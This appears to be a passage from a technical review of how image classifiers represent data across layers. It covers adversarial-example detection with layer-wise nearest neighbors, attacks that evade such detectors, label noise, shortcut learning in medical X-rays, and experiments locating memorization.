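Adversarial images allow a cleaner comparison than natural errors because each one has an unaltered original that the network classifies correctly. Researchers know the true class and can compare the neighbors of both versions at every layer. A photo of a bird that the network mistakes for an airplane has no such original, so it is hard to say how its neighbors would have looked without the error. However, natural errors may not develop across the layers in the same way as deliberately produced ones.

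### More candidate labels in the early layers

Papernot and McDaniel made this comparison with convolutional networks for MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB, a set of photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign. They altered test images with three standard attacks. The fast gradient sign method changes the pixels in a single step, the basic iterative method takes many small steps, and the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a change just large enough to alter the prediction.

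For the traffic signs, Papernot and McDaniel counted the different labels among the 75 nearest training images at each layer. In the lower layers, adversarial images had more labels among their neighbors than clean images did. The number fell toward the output for both. Adversarial images also had fewer neighbors whose label matched the network's prediction, especially after the Carlini-Wagner attack. They conclude that the attacks introduce ambiguity in the early layers, which later leads to the error.

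The count is weak evidence for this, because a few stray neighbors can raise it. The plot also includes only clean and adversarial images. Random noise of the same size might mix the early neighbors just as much without changing the prediction.

### Recovering the true class from pooled neighbors

If the early neighbors of an adversarial image still belong to its true class, they may outvote the later ones. Papernot and McDaniel tested this with their pooled vote, which goes to the class with the most neighbors over all layers. On clean images, it was about as accurate as the network itself (93.6% against 93.4% for traffic signs). On adversarial images, it was more accurate in every case:

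| Data set | Attack | Network accuracy | Pooled accuracy | Gain as a share of the network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fast gradient sign | 27.1% | 54.9% | 38% |
| MNIST | Basic iterative | 0.7% | 16.8% | 16% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% | 94% |
| SVHN | Fast gradient sign | 9.3% | 28.6% | 21% |
| SVHN | Basic iterative | 4.7% | 17.9% | 14% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 4.7% | 80.5% | 80% |
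| GTSRB | Fast gradient sign | 12.3% | 22.3% | 11% |
| GTSRB | Basic iterative | 6.5% | 13.6% | 8% |
| GTSRB | Carlini-Wagner | 3.0% | 74.5% | 74% |

An invented example shows how two attacks that fool the network equally well can give such different results. Suppose that a network has four layers and that two altered photographs of a stop sign both end up classified as "speed limit":

| Layer | Photograph A: stop / speed limit | Photograph B: stop / speed limit |
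|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 / 0 | 40 / 15 |
| 2 | 60 / 10 | 20 / 45 |
| 3 | 20 / 50 | 5 / 68 |
| 4 | 0 / 75 | 0 / 75 |
| Total | 150 / 135 | 65 / 203 |

The pooled vote is right for photograph A and wrong for photograph B, although their last layers are identical. The high recovery after the Carlini-Wagner attack suggests that most of its images resemble A, because their early representations stay near the true class. The basic iterative method seems to move the early representations much farther. Papernot and McDaniel suggest that its images take on some characteristics of the wrong class, which would also explain why other networks often misclassify them.

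The size of the changes may explain part of the difference. The Carlini-Wagner attack keeps its changes small, while the other two could change each pixel by up to a fixed amount. But the fast gradient sign and basic iterative methods had the same limit on each data set, and the pooled vote still corrected more errors from the fast gradient sign method. The direction of the change therefore seems to matter as well as its size. The totals don't show which layers the votes came from, and a Carlini-Wagner image that barely crosses the border between two classes may keep some neighbors from its true class even in the late layers.

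### Images built to mislead the neighbors

None of these three attacks took the neighbors into account, and a detector can do very well until someone designs images to evade it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) tested a detector that used a network's inner layers and had caught 99% of the images from simpler attacks. Images built to fool both the network and the detector defeated it completely, and still looked the same as the originals.

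Papernot and McDaniel therefore ran a harder test by altering images to match the first-layer representation of an image from another class. This changed the pooled prediction for 19.6% of MNIST images and 70.0% of SVHN images. They argued that the images that changed the prediction had become ambiguous to people too, or showed the wrong digit. If so, the labels of the early neighbors were not wrong, because the image itself had changed. This argument relies on their own inspection of the altered images.

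Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, tested the method on MNIST with a stronger attack than Papernot and McDaniel used in 2018, keeping the same network design and k = 75. When each pixel could change by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the stronger attack reduced pooled accuracy from 98.83% to 17.44%, while the 2018 attack had left it at 88.91%. At a limit of 0.3, the stronger attack reduced pooled accuracy to zero, while the 2018 attack had changed 19.6% of predictions.

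Many of these images still showed the original digit. Sitawarin and Wagner report that limiting the change to each pixel usually spread the changes over the whole picture without noticeably altering the digit. When they limited the total change instead, the images were often closer to what Papernot and McDaniel had described. One six, for instance, lost part of the line that distinguishes it from a five. So the 2018 reply is right about some images but does not explain the method's failure.

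Sitawarin and Wagner also displayed the five nearest neighbors of an image of a six at each of four layers. All 20 neighbors of the clean image were sixes. In the altered versions that fooled the pooled vote, the first-layer neighbors were still mostly sixes, but most of the neighbors at later layers were fives. An attacker therefore doesn't need to match the wrong class at the first layer, because neighbors from the later layers can outnumber those from the first.

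In this example, the labels still changed between the lower and higher layers, which was the warning sign Papernot and McDaniel originally proposed. The pooled vote doesn't show this change because it doesn't take the order of the layers into account. A detector that compared the first layer's vote with the last would have flagged this six. But on CIFAR-10, where about two thirds of votes in raw pixels are wrong, a similar rule would also flag many ordinary images that the network classifies correctly.

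Papernot and McDaniel computed a credibility score from the pooled votes as a safeguard. Most of the altered digits scored below 0.1, but with that value as the threshold, 28% of the adversarial images at the 0.2 limit and 43% at the 0.3 limit still passed. The threshold also reduced accuracy on clean digits to 91.15%, which is low for MNIST.

### The cost of complete agreement

A year later, the two researchers measured how much an image must change before its neighbors agree on the wrong class. In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) measured the size of a change as the Euclidean distance between the pixels of the original and altered images. They used 100 correctly classified MNIST digits for each method:

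| Result of the change | Average size of change |
|---|---|
| The ordinary network misclassifies the digit | 1.40 |
| The pooled vote misclassifies the digit | 1.75 |
| A network trained on adversarial images misclassifies the digit | 2.83 |
| About 98% of neighbors across the layers support the wrong class | 3.39 |
| All neighbors at every layer support the wrong class | 4.03 |

Changing the pooled vote required only a slightly larger alteration to the image than fooling the network did, and training on adversarial images gave more protection. Making every neighbor agree on the wrong class required a change more than twice as large as flipping the pooled vote. Sitawarin and Wagner report that changes of this size were clearly visible and contained features of the wrong digit. This partly supports the 2018 reply, since it seemed hard to make all the early neighbors agree on the wrong class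 without changing which digit the image showed.

They caution that a better search might find smaller changes. The size of a change also doesn't reliably show whether an image's meaning has changed. In their 2019 experiment, images whose pixels could each change by at most 0.2 changed by an average of 3.48 overall, slightly more than the 3.39 in the table, yet the digits generally kept their meaning.

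Disagreement among neighbors is also unusually easy to notice in MNIST. Judging by the credibility scores in the 2020 experiment, nearly three quarters of ordinary digits have more than about 98% of their neighbors, counted across all layers, in their own class, so even a handful of neighbors from other classes is unusual. In more varied photographs, many ordinary images have mixed neighbors in the early layers, so an adversarial image with mixed neighbors there might not stand out.

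### Detecting inconsistency without labels

Adversarial images can also show inconsistencies across layers that don't involve class labels. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, compared clean images with altered versions and measured how much the difference between them grew from one layer to the next. They set an upper limit for each step based on harmless changes such as crops, flips and random noise. Across 12 combinations of data set and network, an average of 87.5% of adversarial images exceeded the limit in at least one step, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly changed ones. The largest step accounted for about 70% of the total growth on average.

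This experiment includes a comparison with random noise, which the 2018 label counts lacked. It also suggests that the difference often grows abruptly, whereas Papernot and McDaniel described it as growing gradually.

A deployed detector does not have the clean version of an image for comparison, so Yun and colleagues built one that examines a single image. They trained small networks on ordinary images to reconstruct the outputs of earlier layers from the last hidden layer. If the reconstruction fails badly at a few layers, the detector treats the image as suspicious. A second score measures how much the prediction changes when the image is slightly transformed.

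Each detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 50%. Papernot and McDaniel's method scored between 51% and 62% on CIFAR-10 and between 69% and 89% on ImageNet. The new detector scored about 96% or more on CIFAR-10 and at least 91% on ImageNet. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of labels, because the older method uses only the labels' pooled totals.

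The new detector was also vulnerable to images built to evade it. Yun and colleagues set it to flag 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and ran an attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector. The system correctly classified or flagged only 21% to 23% of the attack images. With a classifier trained on adversarial images, that share was above 93%, so most of the protection came from the classifier.

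Other studies differ on where adversarial images stand out most. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) found that the deepest layers best separated them from ordinary images. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that adversarial images already produced unusual features in the early layers. Both can be true if a small early difference grows through later layers. *NeuroTrace* (2026) recorded how information flows between layers and found that detectors using these records worked across different types of attack. However, detecting an unfamiliar attack is easier than detecting one designed to evade the detector.

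### What the labels add

A measure of inconsistency can show that something is wrong with an image, while neighbor labels can also suggest its original class. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, used this in a detector that compares an image's neighbors at each layer with what is usual for each class there. Let $n_i$ be the number of the k neighbors with label i, and let $\pi_{i|c}$ be the usual share of label i among the neighbors of ordinary images from class c at that layer. The deviation from class c is

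$$T(x,c) = \sum_i n_i \log\frac{n_i}{k\,\pi_{i|c}}$$

The deviation is 0 when the counts match the usual shares exactly. As an invented example, suppose a network predicts "dog" for an image whose ten neighbors at an early layer are 2 dogs, 7 cats and 1 frog:

| Comparison group | Usual shares: dog / cat / frog | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Images that the network predicts as "dog" | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | 3.73 |
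| Images of cats | 0.25 / 0.65 / 0.10 | 0.07 |

The neighbors are unusual for a dog and normal for a cat, which suggests that someone altered a photograph of a cat. The comparison uses the usual shares at each layer, so mixed early neighbors do not count against an image if they are normal for its predicted class. Raghuram and colleagues expect natural errors, by contrast, to have neighbors that are typical of both the true and predicted classes. The birds that resemble airplanes would fit this description.

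On CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST, their detector outperformed five others in almost all the tests with adversarial images. Papernot and McDaniel's method did well in some tests and failed in others. The tests included images built to shift the pooled neighbor counts toward the wrong class, so the usual shares at each layer seem to add information that pooling loses. But an attack on the detector's own score would be a harder test, because the attack used here targeted the pooled total and assumed only partial knowledge of the detector.

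Early disagreement is therefore a good sign of adversarial images from attacks that make small changes and do not target the neighbors, but not of adversarial images in general. The basic iterative method defeated most pooled votes without targeting the neighbors, and attacks that did target them were even more effective. On MNIST, removing the disagreement from every layer seems to require a visible change to the digit. An attacker may need to change a photograph much less if its early neighbors are normally mixed, because the neighbors only have to look normal for the predicted class.

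## Experiments with altered labels, features and training objectives

In the adversarial experiments, researchers altered images but not the network. They can also alter the training, for example by giving images wrong labels or adding a misleading cue. They then know which images the network has to memorize, or which shortcut it might learn, and can check whether the neighbors' labels reveal the memorization or the shortcut.

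### Random labels

Baldock and colleagues replaced the labels of 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones and trained five VGG16 networks on the result. The random labels stayed the same throughout training, so a network could learn them, but only by memorizing individual images. The k-NN votes for mislabeled images tended to match the original class in the early layers and shifted to the assigned label in later layers. A photograph of a dog labeled "ship", for instance, would get the vote "dog" in early layers and "ship" in later ones.

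The network's predictions changed in the same order during training as the votes did across layers. Baldock and colleagues plotted the accuracy of the whole network at successive training steps and the accuracy of the votes at successive layers of the finished network. Both plots included the test images, the correctly labeled training images, and the mislabeled ones, which they scored against both the original and the assigned labels. In both plots, predictions for the mislabeled images first matched the original labels, then matched them less often as agreement with the assigned labels rose.

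The resemblance is between averages, so it doesn't show that the images whose predictions switched last in training also switched last across the layers. The two plots also describe different things, because the network answers "dog" for the photograph above early in training, but the finished network answers "ship" whatever the votes at its early layers.

A vote among 30 neighbors filters out label noise by itself, which makes the early votes for the original class less surprising. If all 30 neighbors of the dog are also dogs, and the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes, about 18 neighbors still have the label "dog" and only one or two have the label "ship". The vote will then be "dog" at any layer where similar images lie close together, even if training hardly changed that layer. For the vote to become "ship", the network has to move the photograph toward others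 with the label "ship". The late switch is therefore better evidence of what training did than the early votes are.

Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, found a similar shift with a different rule. At each layer, they averaged the representations of training images that shared a label, then assigned each image to the nearest average. They defined the effective depth as the first layer where this rule reproduces nearly all the given labels. In a ten-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with up to 2% errors allowed, the effective depth rose from 5 to 6 when 10% or 25% of the labels were random. In a narrower network trained on MNIST, with up to 1% errors allowed, it rose from 5 to 10 when only 2% of the labels were random.

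The definition of effective depth makes some increase likely. A layer that sorted the digits perfectly by what they show would get almost 2% of the given labels wrong, which is over the limit. The effective depth must therefore be a layer where the network has already fitted many of the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, that layer came well before the end of the network, so memorized labels can appear before the last layers. In the last hidden layer, the rule reproduced the given labels with or without the noise, so high agreement there shows only that the network has fitted its labels, which may be wrong.

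Galanti and colleagues also noticed that their rule, when applied at intermediate layers, tended to resist the noise better than the full network did. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) reports a similar result for a small network that learned mathematical tasks from partly wrong labels. A separate predictor using only the first layer's outputs did better than the whole network, and it kept improving while the network overfitted. The proposed explanation, that the final readout overfits but the features do not, is tentative.

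Label noise does not remove all early agreement. In *Sample Selection via Contrastive Fragmentation for Noisy Label Regression* (2025), networks learned to distinguish between pairs of contrasting groups of examples. Even with 40% label noise, more than a quarter of the examples in each pair had a prediction depth of 0. With only two groups, some of these matches are probably due to chance.

### Two pictures in one image

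A wrong label affects one image, while a spurious feature can affect a whole class and give the network an alternative to the real task. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, tested whether prediction depth can forecast when a network will use such a feature. They call a spurious feature s harmful if breaking its link with the label would make the training data harder for the network:

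$$\Psi(X,y) < \Psi(X,y \mid do(s))$$

Here Ψ is the difficulty of predicting the label y from the input X, and do(s) means setting s independently of the label. Murali and colleagues measured difficulty by the average prediction depth.

They stacked two small pictures to make each image. The bottom picture showed the real task, such as telling coats from dresses. The top picture was a cue that matched the label perfectly during training. For example, every coat might have an airplane above it and every dress a car. After training a ResNet18 on these images, the team blanked out the top picture in the test images to see whether the network could still do the real task. The numbers in parentheses are mean prediction depths for the separate data sets, and the accuracies are averages over four runs:

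| Cue (top) | Real task (bottom) | Easier | Accuracy with cue | Accuracy without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | task | 99.12% | 98.95 ± 0.30% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | cue | 99.95% | 50.75 ± 2.96% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | KMNIST (5) | task | 98.91% | 98.30 ± 1.08% |
| MNIST (2.2) | KMNIST (5) | cue | 99.97% | 50.48 ± 2.64% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | MNIST (2.2) | task | 99.74% | 99.5 ± 0.66% |
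| KMNIST with patch (1.1) | MNIST (2.2) | cue | 99.97% | 68.78 ± 20.03% |

KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, and the patch is a small white square in the corner of every image in one class. Each task has two classes, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The network learned almost nothing usable about the clothes or the characters when the cue was a digit, but it learned the real task and relied little on the cue when the cue was an airplane or a car. Accuracy with the cue in place was above 98% in every row, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the problem.

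In the last row, accuracy varied greatly between runs. Four runs with accuracies of 50%, 50%, 80% and 95%, for example, would have about the same mean and spread. Murali and colleagues point out that the two mean depths differ by only about 1 in this row, compared with 1.7 and 2.8 in the other two rows with an easy cue. They suggest that when the cue and the task are about equally easy, the random seed affects which one the network learns. This is plausible, but the evidence is only four runs of one combination.

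Murali and colleagues also trained groups of linear models, which have no hidden layers, and measured how uncertain their predictions were. This uncertainty ranked the patched KMNIST, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST and CIFAR-10 in the same order as prediction depth did, so it would also have predicted these results. The experiment therefore supports the claim that networks tend to use easy cues over harder ones, but it doesn't show that the layer where the votes settle has any special role.

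In the tests above, the cue predicted the label perfectly. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) found that a network can favor an easy cue over a more reliable one. Each image contained a circle and a square, and the color of each shape indicated the class. When the circle was larger, ResNet18 relied too heavily on its color, even if the square's color was the better guide. A larger shape also covers more pixels, so it contributes more to the distances between images. An image's nearest neighbors in early layers may therefore share the easy cue that the network learns.

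### Early peaks in medical images

Murali and colleagues next looked at the distribution of prediction depths across a whole data set. They gave each class in a ten-class version of KMNIST a white patch in its own position. The mean prediction depth in VGG16 fell from 5.25 to 1.06, and the predictions for most images settled in the first layers. The network trained with patches classified only about 8% of the unpatched characters correctly, while a network trained without them reached about 98%.

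For two collections of chest X-rays, the distributions had a similar tall peak within the first four layers of the 121-layer network DenseNet-121. In one collection, the COVID-19 images and the healthy images came from different sources. In the other, 90% of the pneumonia images came from one hospital data set and 90% of the healthy ones from another. A network could therefore do well by recognizing the source. Diagnosing these diseases is hard even for people, so Murali and colleagues considered agreement in such early layers suspicious. They then used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influence an output, and it highlighted areas outside the lungs.

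A third collection contained a cue that nobody had planted. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a drain in an X-ray often accompanies the diagnosis. The network ranked a random patient with a collapsed lung above a random healthy patient 94% of the time if the sick patient had a drain, and 74% if not. This suggests that the network used the drains, although patients with and without them may also differ in how visible the disease is. The drain labels came from another network, so some may be wrong.

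Peaks at layers 4 and 40 were already present after the first epoch (one pass through the training data) and stayed nearly the same size throughout training. In the other data sets with spurious features, the early peak was visible by the second epoch, while accuracy alone did not reveal the spurious features. With only two classes, though, some of the early agreement may be due to chance.

Murali and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on photographs of cows and birds, with 90% of the cows on grass and 90% of the birds on water. The distribution of prediction depths peaked at the first layer, and the network correctly classified only 59.9% of test images with swapped backgrounds. After training with equal numbers of each animal on each background, the depths shifted to later layers and accuracy on swapped backgrounds rose to 80.2%. Both networks had two classes, so chance alone does not explain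 the shift.

### When a prediction depth is undefined

Early in training, many votes are nearly tied, so Murali and colleagues leave some depths undefined. They search for 29 neighbors, and if p is the fraction belonging to one of the two classes, a vote is invalid when

$$|p - 0.5| < 0.1$$

Votes with splits from 12 against 17 to 17 against 12 are invalid. If any vote in the last three layers is invalid, the image has no prediction depth. For example, an image with 26, 17 and 27 neighbors from the predicted class in those layers has no prediction depth, although that class wins all three votes. Under the original definition by Baldock and colleagues, a narrow win counts like any other.

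As training on the X-rays with chest drains continued, fewer images had undefined depths, and a peak at layer 88 grew by a similar amount. The rule keeps unsettled images from being counted too soon, but it covers only the last three layers. An early peak can therefore still include images whose first votes were split 15 neighbors to 14.

### The link to usable information

Murali and colleagues connect prediction depth with usable information, which measures how much a given kind of model can learn about the label from the input. For one image x with label y, it is

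$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g'(y \mid x) - \log_2 g(y)$$

Here g′ is the probability that a model assigns to the correct label when it receives the image, and g is the probability from a model that receives no image. If these are 0.9 and 0.5, the image provides about 0.85 bits. The average over all images is the usable information in the data set. Encrypting the images would preserve all their information in principle, but most models could use little of it.

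Murali and colleagues argue that if a spurious feature lowers the prediction depths enough, a convolutional network has at least as much usable information with the feature as without it. Their proof makes four assumptions about a network with N layers:

- The layers above any given layer make the best possible use of its output.
- The layers above some layer K can compute anything that a vote among 29 neighbors can, and more.
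- The information available to a neighbor vote grows at every layer, by at least τ and at most ε.
- All but a fraction ψ of the images with the spurious feature have a depth of at most L, and all but a fraction ψ of those without it have a depth greater than K. L must also be somewhat smaller than N.

The third assumption is doubtful, because Mercier and Santin often found that predictions from neighbors became less accurate in the last stages of a network. The proof also has a gap. It derives a minimum for the data with the feature and a maximum for the data without it, and the minimum reaches the maximum only if

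$$(K-L)\,\tau \ge (N-K)\,\varepsilon + \psi M$$

where M is the negative logarithm of the rarest class's frequency. The four assumptions do not guarantee this. The gap between the depths must be large, and few layers may remain above K.

The team's measurements still agree with the conclusion. The mean depth was 53.43 when every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75.33 when none did. The network's average remaining uncertainty about the diagnosis was 0.117 with the drains and 0.232 without them. The patch in KMNIST also lowered both measures.

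### Early agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient

A harmful cue can appear in early or later layers, depending on the type of cue. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) added one of three cues to chest X-rays so that it matched the diagnosis perfectly in training: faint noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square in a random place. They then trained a linear probe at each layer of a ResNet-18 and measured its confidence. The noise made probes in the earliest layers far more confident than they should have been, compared with probes on a network trained without a cue. The squares had this effect mainly in later layers.

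Yet the finished networks relied almost completely on all three cues. The share of sick patients they detected differed by 99 to 100 percentage points between images that fitted the planted pattern and those that contradicted it. Someone looking only for an early peak could therefore miss the squares. These results come from probes. Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024) used prediction depth instead in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, and also found that the layer where a shortcut appeared was related to its visual complexity.

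Early agreement can also be harmless, as it probably is for most Fashion-MNIST images. If all of a cow photograph's neighbors are labeled "cow" from the first layer onward, they may resemble it because they show similar cows or similar green grass. The agreement profile is the same in both cases. Looking at the neighbors may suggest which explanation is right, and editing the photograph to put the cow on a beach would test it.

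### A loss that stops at the right answer

Images with small output margins tend to have high prediction depths. Baldock and colleagues therefore tested whether training that does not encourage large margins would make the classes separate later. The usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a network for raising the correct class's score after the prediction is already right. The team replaced it with a zero-margin hinge loss:

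$$\ell(x) = \sum_{j \ne y} \max(0,\; z_j - z_y)$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class. The published formula reverses the two scores, which would penalize correct answers. If a photograph of a horse scores 3.0 for "horse" and 2.9 for "deer", this loss is zero, so the photograph has no further effect on the weights.

They also replaced the usual small batches with full-batch training, in which every update uses all the training images, and made each update very small. They trained VGG16 on 4,096 photographs of horses and deer with each combination:

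| Loss | Training | Mean accuracy | Mean output margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | small batches | 87.6% | 16 |
| Cross-entropy | full batch | 86.7% | 11 |
| Zero-margin hinge | small batches | 83.9% | 0.06 |
| Zero-margin hinge | full batch | 69.5% | 0.0002 |

Only the last combination delayed the sorting of the training images until the final layers. But accuracy also fell by 18 points, so more than the margin changed. Baldock and colleagues acknowledge that many unknown factors may have contributed.

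The third row is evidence against a simple effect of the margin, because its margin was more than 250 times smaller than the first row's, yet the classes still separated before the last layers. The size of the margin also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying the final layer's weights and offsets by 0.001 would make every margin a thousand times smaller without changing any prediction or any neighbor at an earlier layer. Another possible explanation, which Baldock and colleagues did not test, is that the small updates stopped once the training images were classified correctly, leaving the early layers close to their random starting weights.

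### Training the classes to mix

Late sorting does not have to reduce accuracy. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, trained networks to keep different classes mixed in the hidden layers. Their measure of mixing for a batch of b images is

$$\ell_{sn} = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i} \log \frac{\sum_{j \ne i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/T}}{\sum_{m \ne i} e^{-\|x_i-x_m\|^2/T}}$$

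For each image i, the fraction is the chance of picking an image with the same label when closer images are more likely to be picked. The temperature T controls how quickly the chance of being picked falls with distance. The fraction is a smooth version of neighbor label agreement, and a high value of the whole expression means low agreement. Frosst and colleagues rewarded high values in the hidden layers while still training the output to be correct.

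Average test accuracy rose from 98.82% to 99.16% on MNIST, from 90.25% to 91.06% on Fashion-MNIST, and from 89.71% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10. The gains are small, but a search over 64 training runs on CIFAR-10 also favored mixing the classes, though it could have favored separating them. Frosst and colleagues suggest that mixing lets the hidden layers represent features that several classes share.

Ordinary training can have a similar effect. In the last block of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 without the extra reward, the classes first separated at every layer. As training continued, they mixed again at all but the final layer.

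## Tests of which layers do the work

If an image's neighbors switch from one class to another at some layer, it is tempting to credit that layer with the decision. A toy network shows why this can be a mistake. Suppose the network answers "dog" when a certain score is negative and "ship" when it is positive. The score starts at −0.9, and each of four layers adds 0.5:

| | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
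|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.9 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The score's sign flips at layer 2, but all four layers contribute equally to the score. Without layer 2, the score would end at 0.6 and the answer would still be "ship". If the score started at −1.9, with all four layers in place, it would end at 0.1 and the sign would flip at layer 4. Removing any one layer would then change the answer, even layer 1, which is three layers before the flip.

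A network whose layers contribute unequally can produce the same table. Suppose layers 3 and 4 add 0.5 only when the score is already positive. Starting from −0.9, the scores are the same as before. But removing layer 1 now leaves the final score at −0.4, so the answer becomes "dog". Removing both layers 3 and 4 still gives "ship". Telling the two networks apart requires changing a layer and observing the output.

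### The claim that late layers memorize

Some researchers have concluded that early layers learn features that also work on new images, while late layers memorize the exceptions. Much of the support comes from Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues' *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021). They shuffled some of the training labels and trained VGG-16 and other image networks until most had learned nearly all the labels, right or wrong. At each layer, they measured how easily flat boundaries could separate groups of images. The mislabeled images separated well by their shuffled labels only in the late layers, and in the early layers they were still grouped by their original classes.

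Stephenson and colleagues also rewound a VGG-16 trained for 1,000 epochs one layer at a time, returning that layer to its weights from earlier in training. Rewinding only the last convolutional layer gave a network with more than 90% of the best test accuracy reached during training.

Baldock and colleagues connected this claim to prediction depth, because predictions that settle in early layers are more consistent and more often correct. In their experiment with random labels, the votes for mislabeled images also switched late. They measured neighbor labels, but did not test which layers the wrong labels depended on.

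### Rewinding and retraining single layers

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues ran such tests on two ResNets and a small vision transformer. They gave wrong labels to 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN. After training, they changed one layer or group of layers and checked whether the network still gave those images their wrong labels.

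Until epoch 30 of 50, the networks reproduced fewer than 20% of the wrong labels. Yet rewinding a finished network's final layers to their weights from before epoch 30 hardly reduced the number of wrong labels it reproduced. Which layers mattered depended on the network and the data. In ResNet-50, for example, the third group of layers mattered most on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST. These layers were also important for correctly labeled images.

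Rewinding a layer can damage a network for reasons unrelated to memorization, because the old layer may not fit the newer layers around it. Maini and colleagues therefore reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze the others, and trained the reset layer on correctly labeled images only. For most layers of a ResNet-9, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabeled images their wrong labels. The retrained layer had never trained on those images after its reset, so the other layers must have contained enough information to reproduce the labels.

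The test is conclusive only when the retrained network reproduces the wrong labels. If it doesn't, the layer may have been necessary, or retraining may have found a different solution. For one layer on MNIST, the network reproduced over 70% of the wrong labels partway through retraining but fewer than 10% at the end. Even if the network can do without any single layer, it may not be able to do without several at once. In the toy network that starts at −0.9, removing any one or two layers leaves the answer unchanged, but removing three changes it.

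Maini and colleagues also measured gradients, which determine the direction and size of weight changes during training. At every layer, the 10% of images with wrong labels contributed about as much to the gradient as all the correctly labeled images, and in nearly the opposite direction. The last layer did not stand out. The mislabeled images therefore influenced every layer during training, but the gradients don't show which of those influences the finished network needed.

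The two rewinding experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Stephenson and colleagues reported accuracy on new images, while Maini and colleagues counted the wrong labels that the network still reproduced on its training images. Rewinding a late layer may improve accuracy on new images without erasing the memorized labels. Stephenson and colleagues also plotted accuracy on the training labels after rewinding. By that measure, early layers took longer than deeper ones to reach their final state, which fits the later findings.

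### Counting the neurons behind a label

Maini and colleagues next looked at individual neurons, counting each channel in a convolutional layer as one neuron. For 1,000 mislabeled and 1,000 correctly labeled CIFAR-10 images, they switched off the most important neuron for each image, then the next, until the network's prediction changed. This took an average of 5.1 neurons for mislabeled images and 15.7 for correctly labeled ones. The neurons were spread over several layers, in a similar way for both kinds of image.

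They conclude that a few neurons are responsible for each memorized label. The toy network suggests another explanation. When the score starts at −0.9, changing the answer requires removing three layers, but when it starts at −1.9, removing one is enough. Each layer changes the score by the same amount in both cases, and only the final score differs. Mislabeled images may likewise need fewer removals because their predictions were already closer to changing.

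Maini and colleagues found better evidence that memorized labels can be confined to a few neurons by training a network for this purpose. Some neurons in each layer were always active, while others were active only for particular training images. When the team switched off the image-specific neurons after training on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the wrong labels fell from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on correctly labeled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, and test accuracy rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Many of the correctly labeled images the network now got wrong were unusual or ambiguous. Ordinary networks are not trained this way, so the result does not show where they store their exceptions.

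### Moving memorization to earlier layers

Training can also change the layers where memorization is visible. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every ImageNet training image one of 100,000 random labels in addition to its real class. They trained a vision transformer on the real classes and tested how well a single linear layer could predict the random labels from the output of each of the transformer's 12 blocks. The transformer was not trained to make the random labels predictable, so predicting them required the block's output to keep individual images distinguishable. The linear layer could predict almost none of the labels from the first block's output and about 70% from the last block's.

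When Becker and colleagues penalized the transformer for making the random labels readable at the last block, the labels became harder to read in the last three blocks and easier to read in blocks 2 to 6. The real classes also became easier to read in earlier blocks. Late memorization in the ordinary network was therefore a result of how it was trained, since the same design could do more of the memorizing in earlier blocks.

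The network may not use the information that makes the labels readable, and the penalty may have made that information harder for a linear layer to read without removing it. Penalizing only the last block had raised test accuracy by up to 1.5 points. Penalizing all 12 blocks made the labels less readable throughout the network but did not improve test accuracy.

### Mislabeled text

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, compared movement between classes with changes to the weights. They fine-tuned four language models, each with 12 layers, on 12 text classification tasks, with wrong labels on 15% of the examples. They then looked for the layers involved in memorization in four ways:

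- replacing layers with those of a model trained on the correct labels
- resetting layers to their weights before fine-tuning and retraining them on correctly labeled examples
- measuring how strongly each layer's weights would have to change for the model to forget the wrong labels
- training probes to detect from a layer's representation whether an example was mislabeled

To check these methods, Dankers and Titov first trained models in which only two known layers could learn the mislabeled task. Replacement and retraining, which change a layer's weights, almost always identified one of those layers as the most important. Gradients and probes, which read information from a layer, did so only slightly more than 60% of the time, even in this simple case.

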